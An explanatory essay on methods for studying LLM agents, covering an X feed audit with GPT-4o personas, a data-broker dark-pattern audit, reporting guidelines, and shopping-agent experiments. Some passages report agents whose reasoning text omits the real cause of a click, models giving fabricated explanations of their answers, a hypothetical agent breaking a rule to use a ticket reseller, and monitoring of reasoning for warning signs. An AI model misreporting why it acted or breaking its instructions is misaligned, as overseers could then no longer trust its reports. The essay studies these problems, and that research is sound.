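An algorithm chooses the posts in X's "For You" feed, while the "Following" feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The team wanted to know whether the algorithm responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. Comparing real users can't easily settle this, because a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old also tend to read and like different things. The team kept behaviour fixed and changed only the signs of age, gender or location that X could observe.

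They wrote 14 personas using American census data and a set of political types from the Pew Research Center. Each persona was to have 80 accounts, divided at random into four groups of 20. In the baseline group, the profile matched the persona. Each of the other groups had one altered signal: the location of its internet address, the birth date given at registration, or the gender suggested by its display name. All 80 accounts used the same persona prompt, which kept the original details. The prompt might describe a man in his thirties or forties in Arizona, while the birth date registered with X made him over 65.

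Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on each feed. The log contains each post, each action and the model's full reply, including the reasoning text.

The paper's abstract gives the number of accounts as 1,120, which is what the team planned. According to an appendix, 294 of them failed X's verification during creation, so only 826 ran, for a median of 12 days out of 24. They still recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts, but someone who read only the abstract would think the study had about a third more accounts than it did.

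### The estimand and the main results

An estimand is the quantity that a study tries to estimate. For one persona, it is

$$\Delta_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y(s_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y(s_0)]$$

Here $Y(s)$ is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts an account receives, when X observes the signal $s$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is its expected value for accounts that follow the policy $\pi$. For example, $s_1$ and $s_0$ might be birth dates that make the user 55 and 25. Because the policy is the same in both terms, the formula measures how much the expected share of toxic posts would change if X believed the user was 55 instead of 25 and the user's way of reacting to posts stayed the same.

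To compare profiles, the team took each day's share of a type of post in the For You feed and subtracted its share in the Following feed. This subtraction could hide part of X's response. Before the fieldwork, the model chose which accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions. If X suggested angrier accounts to profiles that looked older, both feeds would become angrier and the difference between them might not change.

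The team also compared the two feeds, ignoring the altered signals. The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in the For You feed than in the other.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
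| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (unclear) | −1.4% (unclear) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (unclear) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

"Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. The changes are relative, so an increase of 39.2% raises toxic posts from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The For You feed showed more right-leaning posts to both political groups and fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning personas.

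The altered profile signals had little average effect. Of 18 estimates, only two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. An older birth date seemed to raise the extra share of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location seemed to lower the extra share of polarizing posts by 1.6 points.

The estimates for individual personas varied much more. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce. For all six outcomes, the team could also reject the hypothesis that every persona's effects were zero. They conclude that X's response to the same signal depends on the kind of user.

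That conclusion is less certain than it seems because the personas didn't all receive the same change. One persona's age changed from 30–49 to over 65, and another's from 30–49 to 18–29. One moved from Arizona to Texas and another from Florida to Colorado. The effects could therefore differ because of the users or because of the changes. For one persona, the published list gives California as both the original and the altered location. The team set locations by state, so X may have received no change at all from that persona's accounts. Readers can find these problems only because the team published every persona's details.

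### Do the model's biases cancel?

GPT-4o may not behave as a real person with the same persona would. Morosini and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between profiles, because "any additive LLM bias cancels" when they subtract one group's results from those of another group with the same persona. Earlier in the paper, they make the claim without the important qualifier "additive".

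Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the model's behaviour shifts the outcome, compared with a real person's, when the profile shows signal $s$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = \Delta_{\text{person}} + b(s_1) - b(s_0)$$

The bias disappears only if it is the same for both profiles. The invented figures below show the share of toxic posts in a feed.

| Who uses the account | Profile says 25 | Profile says 55 | Difference |
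|---|---|---|---|
| A real person | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| A model whose behaviour adds 2 points to both | 6% | 7% | 1 point |
| A model whose behaviour multiplies both by 1.5 | 6% | 7.5% | 1.5 points |

The bias cancels in the second row, but in the third it makes the effect of age look 50% larger than it is. The third case is quite plausible, since a recommendation algorithm may combine a user's profile with their clicks. If X gave more weight to an opened thread when the user seemed older, a model that opened many threads would exaggerate the effect of age.

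The study's conclusion that effects vary between personas strengthens this worry. If X's response to a birth date depends on how the user behaves, it will also depend on any way the model behaves unlike a person, so there is less reason to think that the model's biases are purely additive.

The comparison is still useful because the team assigned the signals at random and the model never received the altered ones, so a difference between two groups would show that X had responded to the signal. The paper is right that this requires only fixed behaviour that is realistic enough to trigger personalization. But the size of the effect applies only to accounts that behave like these, so the study can't show how differently X treats ordinary older and younger users.

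Even this narrower comparison could be invalid if, for example, the model learned about the altered signal. The harness sent GPT-4o only the post and its details, but an agent that worked from screenshots might also receive the account's display name, and it could then behave differently as "James" than as "Emily". The team's logs can be used to check for this. The model reacted to between 62.5% and 63.7% of posts in all four groups, so its overall activity hardly differed.

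Losing more accounts from one group than another is also a risk. Once accounts were running, the team found no sign that X shut down one group faster than another. More accounts failed during creation, when the location group lost 89 of its planned 280 and the baseline group lost 61. The team argues that these failures can't bias the results because accounts in the same group are interchangeable. That is probably close to true, but the accounts had different names and internet addresses. If X rejected the ones that looked most suspicious, the remaining accounts might not be typical.

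Labelling errors that affect both feeds equally still distort the comparison between them, because the table reports ratios. Suppose toxic posts make up 2% of one feed and 4% of the other, so the true increase is 100%. If the labelling software wrongly adds 2 percentage points to both, the shares become 4% and 6%, and the measured increase falls to 50%. A second language model, gpt-oss-20b, labelled political and polarizing posts, so it is part of the instrument too. The team checked its labels against 200 posts labelled by people, but the paper doesn't report how often the two sets of labels agreed.

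### An instruction to react to every fifth post

The team required at least one reaction every five posts so that X would have enough activity to learn from. But the harness sent each post in a separate request with no record of earlier actions, so the model's input didn't show whether it had ignored the last four posts.

Morosini and colleagues report that the accounts respected the rule anyway, because only 1.17% of the gaps between two reactions contained five or more ignored posts. A simple calculation suggests a different explanation. The model ignored 37.1% of posts overall. If it had decided about each post independently, with no attempt to count, the share of gaps with at least five ignored posts would be

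$$0.371^5 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7%. The rule looks well observed simply because the model reacted so often.

The agent reacted to about 63% of posts, three times the minimum in its instruction. It opened the replies in 57.1% of cases and liked the post in 5.8%, but followed only 13 authors in more than 243,000 decisions. Few people can use social media this way. The paper doesn't report a trial without the instruction, so it is unclear how much of this activity the instruction caused.

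The reactions matter because X can use them to choose later posts. The persona prompt gave the persona's age, gender, home, race and education, followed by a long description of its political type. It didn't include a job, a favourite sport or any other interest. A model given that description and told to react regularly may react mostly to political posts, and X may then show it more of them. This could have inflated the results for political posts. The logs contain the text of every post and the action taken, so the team could test this by comparing reactions to political and other posts.

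When a prompt contains a decision rule, the researcher should publish its exact wording, say whether the model had the information it needed to follow the rule, and count how often it did so. She can also run a few accounts without the rule. If their feeds look much the same as the others, readers can worry less that the rule shaped the results.

### An audit of 456 data brokers

In the X audit, the researchers measured the response to the agent's behaviour. An agent can also make the judgments that become the data. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) studied how well an agent does this on the websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California gives people the right to request a copy of the data a company holds about them. The agent had to find each broker's request form and report any dark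 patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct users. Examples include instructions scattered over several pages and a form that demands a government identity document without good reason.

The team found 456 working websites in California's official register of brokers and chose 100 at random for people to examine first. One person went through the request process on each site using their own details, stopped before submitting anything, and recorded the screen and a spoken commentary. Two annotators then labelled 20 of the recordings separately, with only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.52). After they discussed their disagreements, kappa rose to 0.74 on another 20, and one of them labelled the remaining 60 alone.

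The agent combined the Browser Use framework with GPT-5. For each site, it returned a yes or no for each of eight dark patterns. For every pattern it reported, it also gave the page, the wording and an explanation.

#### Lost workflows

The agent completed 95% of the first 100 sites and 89% of the other 356 by the framework's own measure, which counted some runs as successful when the agent had filled in only part of a form. The rates fell to 87% and 79% after the team added its own check.

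| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Browser crashes, timeouts and network faults | 26.7% |
| CAPTCHAs and other security barriers | 25.8% |
| The agent found the form but didn't reveal all of it | 24.4% |
| The agent couldn't find the form | 10.1% |
| Instructions in a format the agent couldn't use, such as some PDFs | 7.8% |
| The agent's own plan or output broke down | 5.1% |

Sun and colleagues excluded all failed sites from their results. This is reasonable for measuring the agent's accuracy, but it could distort an estimate of how common dark patterns are. If the agent couldn't find a form, the broker may have hidden it, which is itself a dark pattern. They acknowledge this and cautiously counted such cases as failures.

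A reader can work out how much the exclusions might matter only because the paper reports how many sites the agent failed to complete. The agent reported unnecessary barriers in 48.6% of the sites it completed. The rate for all 356 sites would be about 38% if none of the failed sites had such barriers, and about 59% if all of them did.

#### Where people had to step in

Nobody helped the agent past a CAPTCHA during a run; people did their work before and after the runs. They labelled the 100 sites, wrote the examples for the better prompts, and checked the agent's explanations. They also read its descriptions of what went wrong and sorted them into the six causes in the table. The team concludes that such agents are best used to flag likely problems, with people deciding the borderline cases. This could still save a lot of time, and the agent costs about $0.52 a site.

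People need to check the agent's results because it can miss many cases of a pattern. For one pattern, hidden information, it detected only 40.5% of the cases that the annotators had found. It reported this pattern in 21.1% of the completed sites, out of 356 in total, but the true figure would be about 44% if its error rates were the same there.

The paper's results table also gives a rate of 21.1% for the 100 annotated sites, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that the annotators found the pattern in about 45% of them. The table appears to show the agent's reports on those sites, although its heading suggests human labels. A published record should state whether each figure comes from a person or a model.

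### How much do prompts and models change a result?

Sun and colleagues tested four versions of their prompt on the annotated sites. The first contained the task and definitions of the dark patterns. The second also told the model to act as an auditor. The third added worked examples, and the fourth added step-by-step reasoning to each example.

Recall is the share of real patterns the agent found, and precision is the share of its reported patterns that were correct. Recall divided by precision gives the number of patterns the agent would report for each real one. The last column uses this ratio to show what researchers would have concluded from a study with each prompt.

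| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Patterns reported for every 100 the annotators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 99 |
| With the role of an auditor | 49.9% | 73.3% | 147 |
| With worked examples | 79.9% | 74.0% | 93 |
| With reasoning in the examples | 88.0% | 74.4% | 85 |

Telling the model that it was an auditor would alone have raised the number of reported dark patterns by about half. A newspaper could have published the resulting figure as a finding about data brokers, even though it was partly caused by the prompt. The first prompt gives almost exactly the right total, but only because its false reports happen to balance the cases it missed. A study that checked only the total would not have discovered these errors.

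The accuracy figures for the last two prompts are probably a little too high, because the team drew some of the worked examples from the same 100 sites on which it then tested the agent. The team removed the details of individual brokers, but the examples still covered the kinds of problem in the test. Testing on sites not used to write the prompts would be better.

Changing the model can matter as much. Suppose 50 of 100 difficult runs succeeded. At the error rates reported in *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 as the grader would accept about 41 of the 100 runs, and Qwen 3.6 27B would accept about 66. A researcher using GPT-5.5 would conclude that the agent usually fails, while one using Qwen would conclude that it usually succeeds. The two graders also received the runs in different ways, so the model alone may not explain the whole gap.

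The harness can change results even when the model and prompt stay the same. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two research agents that had the same model, task prompt and computing budget in machine-learning competitions. One harness kept revising a single solution, while the other developed several branches at once. The first agent changed direction in 9% of its edits and the second in 58%, compared with 25% for people. These agents wrote code and didn't browse, so the figures don't carry over to websites, but they show that a record of only the model and prompt may leave out much of what determined an agent's behaviour.

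### What researchers should publish

The most detailed advice comes from software engineering. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) draws on the work of 22 researchers, who revised the text several times up to June 2026. Under these guidelines, researchers must report the exact model or tool version, the date of the study, every setting they chose that affects the output, and all prompts. If code fills in part of a prompt, they must explain how. They should also report default settings, how they developed the prompts, and why they chose that model.

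This detail is needed because studies with language models have been hard to repeat. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers from 2024, 18 of which used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of those 18 shared enough for anyone to run the study again, and none of the five fully reproduced its original results.

The guidelines also warn against relying on a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word. Small differences in how processors do arithmetic can still change the output, and a company may alter a model without changing its name. Some providers supply a "fingerprint" that reveals such a change, but researchers can't use it to restore the old version. They should therefore save the model's original replies.

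The X audit would meet most of these requirements. It gives the full prompts, the actions, the dates and the temperature. But it identifies the model only as GPT-4o, with no dated version, so a reader can't tell whether the accounts all used the same version for the whole 24 days. If OpenAI had replaced the model during that time, the "fixed" policy would have changed too.

The guidelines are for work with text, and a browsing study needs further documentation. Websites change, so the researcher has to save the pages and record when and from where the agent visited them. She also has to record whether the agent was logged in, since a shop may show members a different price. Another team probably can't repeat the same visits a year later, but it can use the saved pages to check whether the agent read them correctly, or give them to a different model and compare the answers.

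The table below is a record for the museum study. All the details are invented.

| What to document | Museum study |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Average standard adult admission for a Saturday at 40 named museums, without donations or booking fees |
| Prompts | System prompt 4 and task prompt 7, in full, with the researcher's personal details replaced by labels |
| Development of the prompts | Six earlier versions, tested on five museums outside the list, with the reason for each change |
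| Model | Requested "example-large"; every reply came from "example-large-2026-08-14" |
| Settings | Temperature 0; all defaults in an attached file |
| Harness | Name and version; sends page text and a screenshot; summarises all but the last ten turns |
| Time and place | 5 October 2026, 12:10 to 14:55 UTC, from London |
| Browser | The researcher's own profile, logged in to her accounts, with cookies from earlier visits |
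| Possible actions | Open a page, click, type, scroll, write to the spreadsheet, ask the researcher |
| Rules in the prompt | Use only the museum's own site; refuse optional cookies; leave the price blank if the site requires an account |
| Rules in code | No form without the researcher's approval; wait five minutes for an answer; stop after 25 turns at one museum |
| Retries | One, at museum 33, because the first request for approval timed out |
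| Human interventions | The researcher approved one form, on the second visit to museum 33 |
| Exclusions | One museum, which required an account |
| Lost runs | Runs 190 and 191 crashed before the sixth museum; none of their prices used |
| Validation | The researcher compared all 39 prices with the saved pages and corrected two: a child's price and a price that included a £2 donation |
| Materials | The log, the saved pages and the uncorrected spreadsheet, with personal data removed |

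The researcher should also report how often the agent followed the rules in the prompt. If the agent took one price from a ticket reseller despite being told to use only official sites, readers need to know.

The record should include runs that contributed no data to the results. A researcher who runs the agent ten times and publishes only the tidiest spreadsheet can make an unreliable agent look reliable. Retries should be recorded too, because if she repeats a visit only when a price looks too high, she will tend to leave erroneously low prices uncorrected.

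The record of validation needs a number as well as a description. In this case, two of the 39 prices were wrong, or about 5%. This is more informative than saying she "checked the results", although she may have missed an error.

Researchers may be unable to publish some of this material because saved pages can contain personal data or copyrighted text, and a company may keep its harness secret. Baltes and colleagues recommend summaries and typical examples when researchers can't share all their prompts, and they ask reviewers to judge whether a team has made reasonable efforts. That seems fair for browsing studies too. Most of the items in the table take a minute to write down during the study but can be very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

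Even a complete record describes only what the researcher set up and what the agent did. It does not show whether a published prompt explains the agent's actions.

### Synthetic accounts, law and ethics

Collecting data through a fake personal account raises problems that visiting a public price page doesn't. Morosini and colleagues obtained an exception from their university's ethics board. Their agents never wrote posts, which limited the effect on other users, but they liked posts about 14,000 times on a live platform.

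To avoid detection, the team also added pauses between actions, spread out account creation, and sent traffic through home internet connections in the right state. Otherwise, X could have suspended the accounts before they had collected enough data. The paper cites an American court decision as permission for researchers to break a platform's terms of service, and the team consulted a law clinic. That ruling may not protect researchers in other countries, and a platform may close such accounts even where the research is lawful.

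Sun and colleagues, by contrast, didn't disguise their agent or try to get around security checks, and accepted that they would lose some sites as a result. They also never submitted a request, which spared the brokers' staff from processing fake ones but meant the study couldn't cover what happens after submission.

Concealment seems easier to justify when a platform could otherwise recognise an audit and change its behaviour than when the researcher could get the data by asking, as with museum prices. In either case, she should report any disguise she used, because it affects both which sites and accounts end up in the data and whether the study was ethical.

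### How one unstated rule changes the average price

Suppose the researcher had left the rule about accounts out of her published record. The prices the agent found at 39 museums add up to £480. The remaining museum charges £30 but shows this price only to people who log in. The average depends on what the agent did at the login wall.

| What the agent did at the login wall | Museums in the average | Average price |
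|---|---|---|
| Asked the researcher to log in and recorded the standard price, £30 | 40 | £12.75 |
| Recorded a member's price, £15 | 40 | £12.38 |
| Skipped the museum | 39 | £12.31 |
| Took a price from a reseller, £34 | 40 | £12.85 |
| Entered 0 for a missing price | 40 | £12.00 |

Each spreadsheet could come from an agent that had read every page correctly. Entering 0 is clearly a mistake, but a sensible person might make any of the other choices if nobody had told her which price to record.

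Skipping one museum lowers the average by 44p. More generally, the average of the remaining museums differs from the average of all of them by

$$\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}} = m \times (\bar{x}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{x}_{\text{skipped}})$$

where $m$ is the share of museums that the agent skipped. In this case,

$$\frac{1}{40} \times (12.31 - 30) \approx -0.44$$

If a fifth of the museums had required an account and the price gap were the same, the average would be about £3.54 too low. If museums with login walls charged the same on average as the others, skipping them would not change the average. The researcher can't tell whether the two groups' prices differ, because she has no prices from the museums with login walls.

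The rule can also create a false trend. Suppose that next year no museum changes its price, but another museum, which charges £30, starts to require an account. The agent skips both, and the average falls from £12.31 to £11.84. A reader who didn't know about the rule would conclude that museums had become cheaper.

If the researcher states the rule, she can deal with the missing price without opening an account. She could report £12.31 as the average for the 39 museums that publish their prices. If she is confident that the missing price is between £0 and £40, she could add that the average for all 40 museums is between £12.00 and £13.00.

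## Can logs and prompts show why the model acted as it did?

Suppose the agent recorded a price of £34 for the museum with the login wall. It took the price from a ticket reseller, although the researcher had told it to use only the museums' own sites. She wants to know what the agent did, whether it followed her instruction, and why it went to the reseller.

A good log can show that the agent clicked a link to the reseller, opened the page and copied the price. If the log includes the page's address, it can also show that the agent broke the rule, because the address isn't the museum's. But these facts don't explain why the agent broke a rule it had kept at 39 other museums, or show whether it will do the same on next year's list.

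Nian and colleagues build their framework around similar questions, but their final question is who was responsible, not why the model chose as it did. They also point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The page in front of the agent held the reseller's link, a login notice and several hundred other words. The log may contain all of this text, but it doesn't show which words influenced the agent's choice.

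Explaining why the agent clicked means identifying what would have had to be different for it not to click. A log records one run under one set of conditions, so it can't show whether the agent would have left the cell blank if the link had been further down the page. But it can rule out some explanations. If the page never called the reseller an "official partner", for example, those words can't be the reason it clicked.

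### Reasoning text as evidence

The text an agent wrote before a click is the obvious place to look for the reason, but it may or may not be accurate. For example, the agent could write, "The museum hides its price, so I'll use a trusted ticket site," which is plausible even if the click actually depended on the link's position.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They changed only the styling of the first item on each page, such as its background colour, size or position, and not its wording. They tested 48 variants on four agents, with 50 trials for each variant, and counted how often the agent clicked the item and how often its reasoning text mentioned it. They used a language model to judge the mentions.

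| Agent | Item's background | Clicked | Mentioned in reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Original | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Orange | 49.6% | 66.8% |
| GLM-4.1v | Original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| GLM-4.1v | Green | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM-4.1v | Orange | 66.0% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4.1v | Yellow | 64.0% | 32.6% |

Giving an item a green background nearly tripled GLM-4.1v's clicks on it, while mentions of the item fell slightly. If both rates cover the same trials, the agent clicked the green item without mentioning it in at least 37.2% of them (77.0% clicks minus 39.8% mentions). The logs of those trials would contain no stated reason for the choice.

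These rows are among the most-clicked of the 48 variants, so chance probably inflates their click rates. GLM-4.1v is also a small model that newer ones have overtaken. Yu and colleagues find that across the four agents, variants with more clicks generally also had more mentions. However, they counted mentions of the item, not its colour. An agent that wrote "this hotel has good reviews" would count as mentioning the hotel even if it chose the hotel because of the orange background.

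The best evidence in favour of reasoning text comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping agents. The researchers had GPT-4o read the agents' reasoning and notes and record which factors they mentioned. Overall, these matched the factors that had changed the agents' choices in randomised trials. Still, the researchers warn that such text may not reflect how the model decided, and that GPT-4o may have misread some of it. GPT-4o also had categories only for price, rating, persuasive sentences and "other", with none for the order in which an agent viewed the products, even though order changed one model's choices by 89 percentage points. A match over thousands of runs also doesn't establish that the explanation of any single run is right.

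The researcher could instead ask the agent afterwards to explain its action. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests such explanations. The experimenters insert a passage into a model's reasoning, for example one that raises concerns about the use of Einstein's name in pseudoscience. If the model then leaves Einstein out of its answer, they ask it why. An explanation counts as disclosure only if it attributes the omission to the inserted reasoning. It counts as fabricated if it gives some other specific reason, and as evasive if it only mentions something like "multiple factors". The paper concludes that the reasoning affects the models' answers but that the models don't acknowledge this when asked. If the same holds for browsing agents, an explanation that the agent gives a month later deserves less trust than the text it wrote before the click.

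Reasoning text can help detect problems even when it explains the model's actions poorly, because monitoring only requires warning signs to appear often enough. Among the DeepSeek models that Zhou and colleagues tested, warning signs appeared before more than 80% of one model's harmful actions but almost never before another's.

Suppose 2% of runs break a rule, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good runs. A run with no flag has about a 0.4% chance of containing a violation if the text reveals 80% of violations, but still about a 2% chance if the text reveals only 1% of them. The researcher needs to know how often a model's text reveals problems before she treats clean text as evidence of a good run. Incriminating text is more useful. If the agent wrote "She said official sites only, but this reseller will do", the rule was evidently still in its context.

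Explanations can also suggest what to test. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) offered agents several identical products, one slightly cheaper than the rest. Some agents that passed over the cheapest wrote that its price might be a "display error" or a "pricing error". A tester could add a note confirming the price and measure whether the agents then chose the cheaper product more often. If they didn't, the stated worry probably wasn't the reason for their original choice.

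### Why the published prompt may not be the prompt in force

The researcher's task prompt may not explain what the agent did, because the model receives much more text than she wrote. A company that supplies an agent usually adds its own system prompt, which customers often can't read and which the company can change at any time. If that system prompt included an instruction never to leave a field empty, the agent might have visited the reseller because of an instruction the researcher has never read.

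Even in open research, the task is a small part of the input. In one example published by Cherep and colleagues, the task consists of one sentence and four short pieces of advice. The harness adds the page, the list of open tabs, the agent's earlier notes, descriptions of nine possible actions and a template for the reply. Any of these could affect the agent's choice.

#### Rules that drop out of a long context

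An instruction can also disappear during the run, if it was in an early message and the harness shortens the history. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, tested this by replaying recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. The tasks were customer service and programming. The study placed a rule either in a protected part of the input or in an ordinary early message, then increased the pressure on the available space:

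$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{data}}}{B_{\text{data}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{data}}$ is the number of tokens in the history and other material to be included, and $B_{\text{data}}$ is the number of tokens available for it. The material doesn't fit when $T_{\text{data}}/B_{\text{data}}$ is above 1.

Rules in the protected part survived at every level. What happened to rules in an ordinary message depended on how the software shortened the history. One AutoGen setting dropped them once the target pressure reached 0.75. Another, which keeps the beginning and end of the history, preserved 43% of them at a pressure of 0.5 and none at 3. An OpenHands setting that summarises old material weakened them. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a rule that allows deletion only after a check succeeds, which a summary turns into permission to clean up "when appropriate". In the museum run, "use only the museum's own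 site" might become "prefer official sources", which would allow the agent to use the reseller.

The study doesn't show that this happens often. Pressure in the original recordings never exceeded 0.113, and the high levels were artificial. In a separate test of 90 runs on five models, no agent proposed an unsafe action, even when the rule was missing or damaged. Even without a rule, a model may well avoid exporting personal data. It is probably less likely to infer that the researcher wants a blank cell instead of a reseller's price, so rules like that seem more vulnerable.

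Keeping rules in a protected place solves most of the problem, as long as they all fit. Santos-Grueiro also tested cases in which the rules could exceed the available space. A harness that reinserted the active rules before each decision still continued with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases. When it first checked that the whole set fitted, it stopped in all 25.

An auditor needs a record of the exact text that the model received at each turn. A log entry that names "task prompt 7" identifies the file the researcher wrote, but it doesn't show whether the last rule in that file was still in the model's input when the agent reached museum 33.

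#### Updates to the model

The model can change while the prompt stays the same. During the study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the team reran some of its shopping experiments with the same products. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release clearly favoured the top row. One fitness watch's share of choices fell by about 25 percentage points.

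That update came with a new name, so a careful log would reveal it. But the team also repeated its main experiment in early August and late September 2025 with three models whose names had not changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown by more than chance would explain. The paper doesn't establish why. Records of only the prompt and the model's name would have been identical even though Gemini's behaviour had measurably changed.

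### Why a rerun can give a different result

The researcher could rerun the session to see whether the agent returns to the reseller. If it doesn't, the log may still be correct, because the website may have changed or the model may have sampled a different output.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but some models don't offer that setting. Cherep and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning models at a temperature of 1. Even at zero, the output can vary because of the arithmetic differences that Baltes and colleagues warn about. Processors round their results after each step, so the order of the steps matters. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can depend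 on how the provider's computers group one customer's request with those of others.

Such differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they can decide which word the model picks next when two options have almost equal scores. One changed word can lead to a different click, which gives the agent a different page. After that, the two runs have different inputs and may have little in common.

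The harness can rerun the agent on saved pages as long as the agent repeats its original actions. But if it clicks a link that it didn't open the first time, the log won't contain that page. A full rerun therefore needs the live site or a working copy of it.

Rerunning the agent several times can still show whether chance plays a part in its choice, for example if it starts from the saved login page 20 times and goes to the reseller in 6 of them. But even a rerun that reproduced every click would not show which part of the page led the agent to the reseller, so someone has to change the page and run the agent again to find out.

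### Testing the policy by experiment

In the audit of X, the researchers held the agent's behaviour fixed to study the platform. A tester can instead study the agent by saving a page, randomly varying one feature across many runs, and comparing the agent's choices. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the runs, so the tester can measure how the agent responds without having to read its policy.

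Suppose the researcher makes two copies of the login page, one with the reseller's link at the top and one with it at the bottom, and runs the agent 200 times on each. It takes the reseller's price in 60 runs with the link at the top and in 20 with the link at the bottom. The estimated effect of position is

$$\frac{60}{200} - \frac{20}{200} = 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28.

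The agent fails in 30% of runs with the link at the top and 10% with it at the bottom. These rates describe the policy in general, not the particular run that was logged. If moving the link to the top never prevents a failure, about two thirds of the failures with the link at the top would not have happened with it at the bottom. The logged run could still belong to the other third, which would have failed either way.

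#### Where a product stands on the page

Most of the published experiments concern shopping agents. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and had to choose a product for a typical person. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and staplers, the team created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored".

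They then fitted a model in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$, the sum of contributions from its position, labels, price, rating, reviews and the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses it is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The table applies the published estimates to eight identical products. An agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

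| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Bottom row, fourth column | 5% | 4% | 12% |

Labels and ratings also affected which products the models chose. If a product started with a 10% chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label raised it to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered the 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, while an extra 0.1 on the rating raised it to between 15.4% and 20.3%.

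The team also told the agents not to let a product's position influence them. This made no statistically significant difference to the effect of position for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row by about a third. An auditor who read only the prompt would have concluded that position played no part. Order still mattered when the agents received the products as a ranked list of text, so the effect wasn't purely visual.

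#### Ratings and persuasive sentences

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. In each trial, the agent had two products open in separate tabs of a test shop and had to put the better one in the basket. Software between the shop and the agent could change a price or insert a sentence under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

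The table gives the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Persuasive sentence | Persuasive sentence, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 (not significant) | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 (not significant) | 9.9 | Not tested |

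For most models, the sentence had a far larger effect when the agent could not decide based on ratings or prices. A single test can therefore badly understate the effect a sentence might have on another page.

The paper says that the agents' biases exceed those of people on every dimension it measured. Its results don't support this for persuasive sentences. When the products had their ordinary ratings and prices, the estimated effect was smaller for nine of the 17 models than for people. The effects were much larger when ratings and prices were equal, but there is no human figure to compare them with.

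A large effect isn't necessarily a fault, either. Choosing the higher-rated product is sensible when the user has stated no preference. To identify harmful influence, a tester needs tasks with a known best answer. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses such tasks. It keeps the user's decision fixed, varies what the website stands to gain, and checks whether the agent still reaches the best outcome for the user.

Prompts changed the effect of persuasive sentences more than the effect of position. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of the persuasive sentences almost disappeared. So an instruction can nearly remove one influence while barely changing another, and you can't tell from its wording which will happen.

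#### Putting a price on influence

How often an agent chooses a product can be misleading. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models descriptions of two similar products and added a sentence to one. They raised that product's price until each model chose it only half the time. The price increase expresses the sentence's effect on the model's choices as an amount of money. The figures below are for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

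| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Extra price that cancels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
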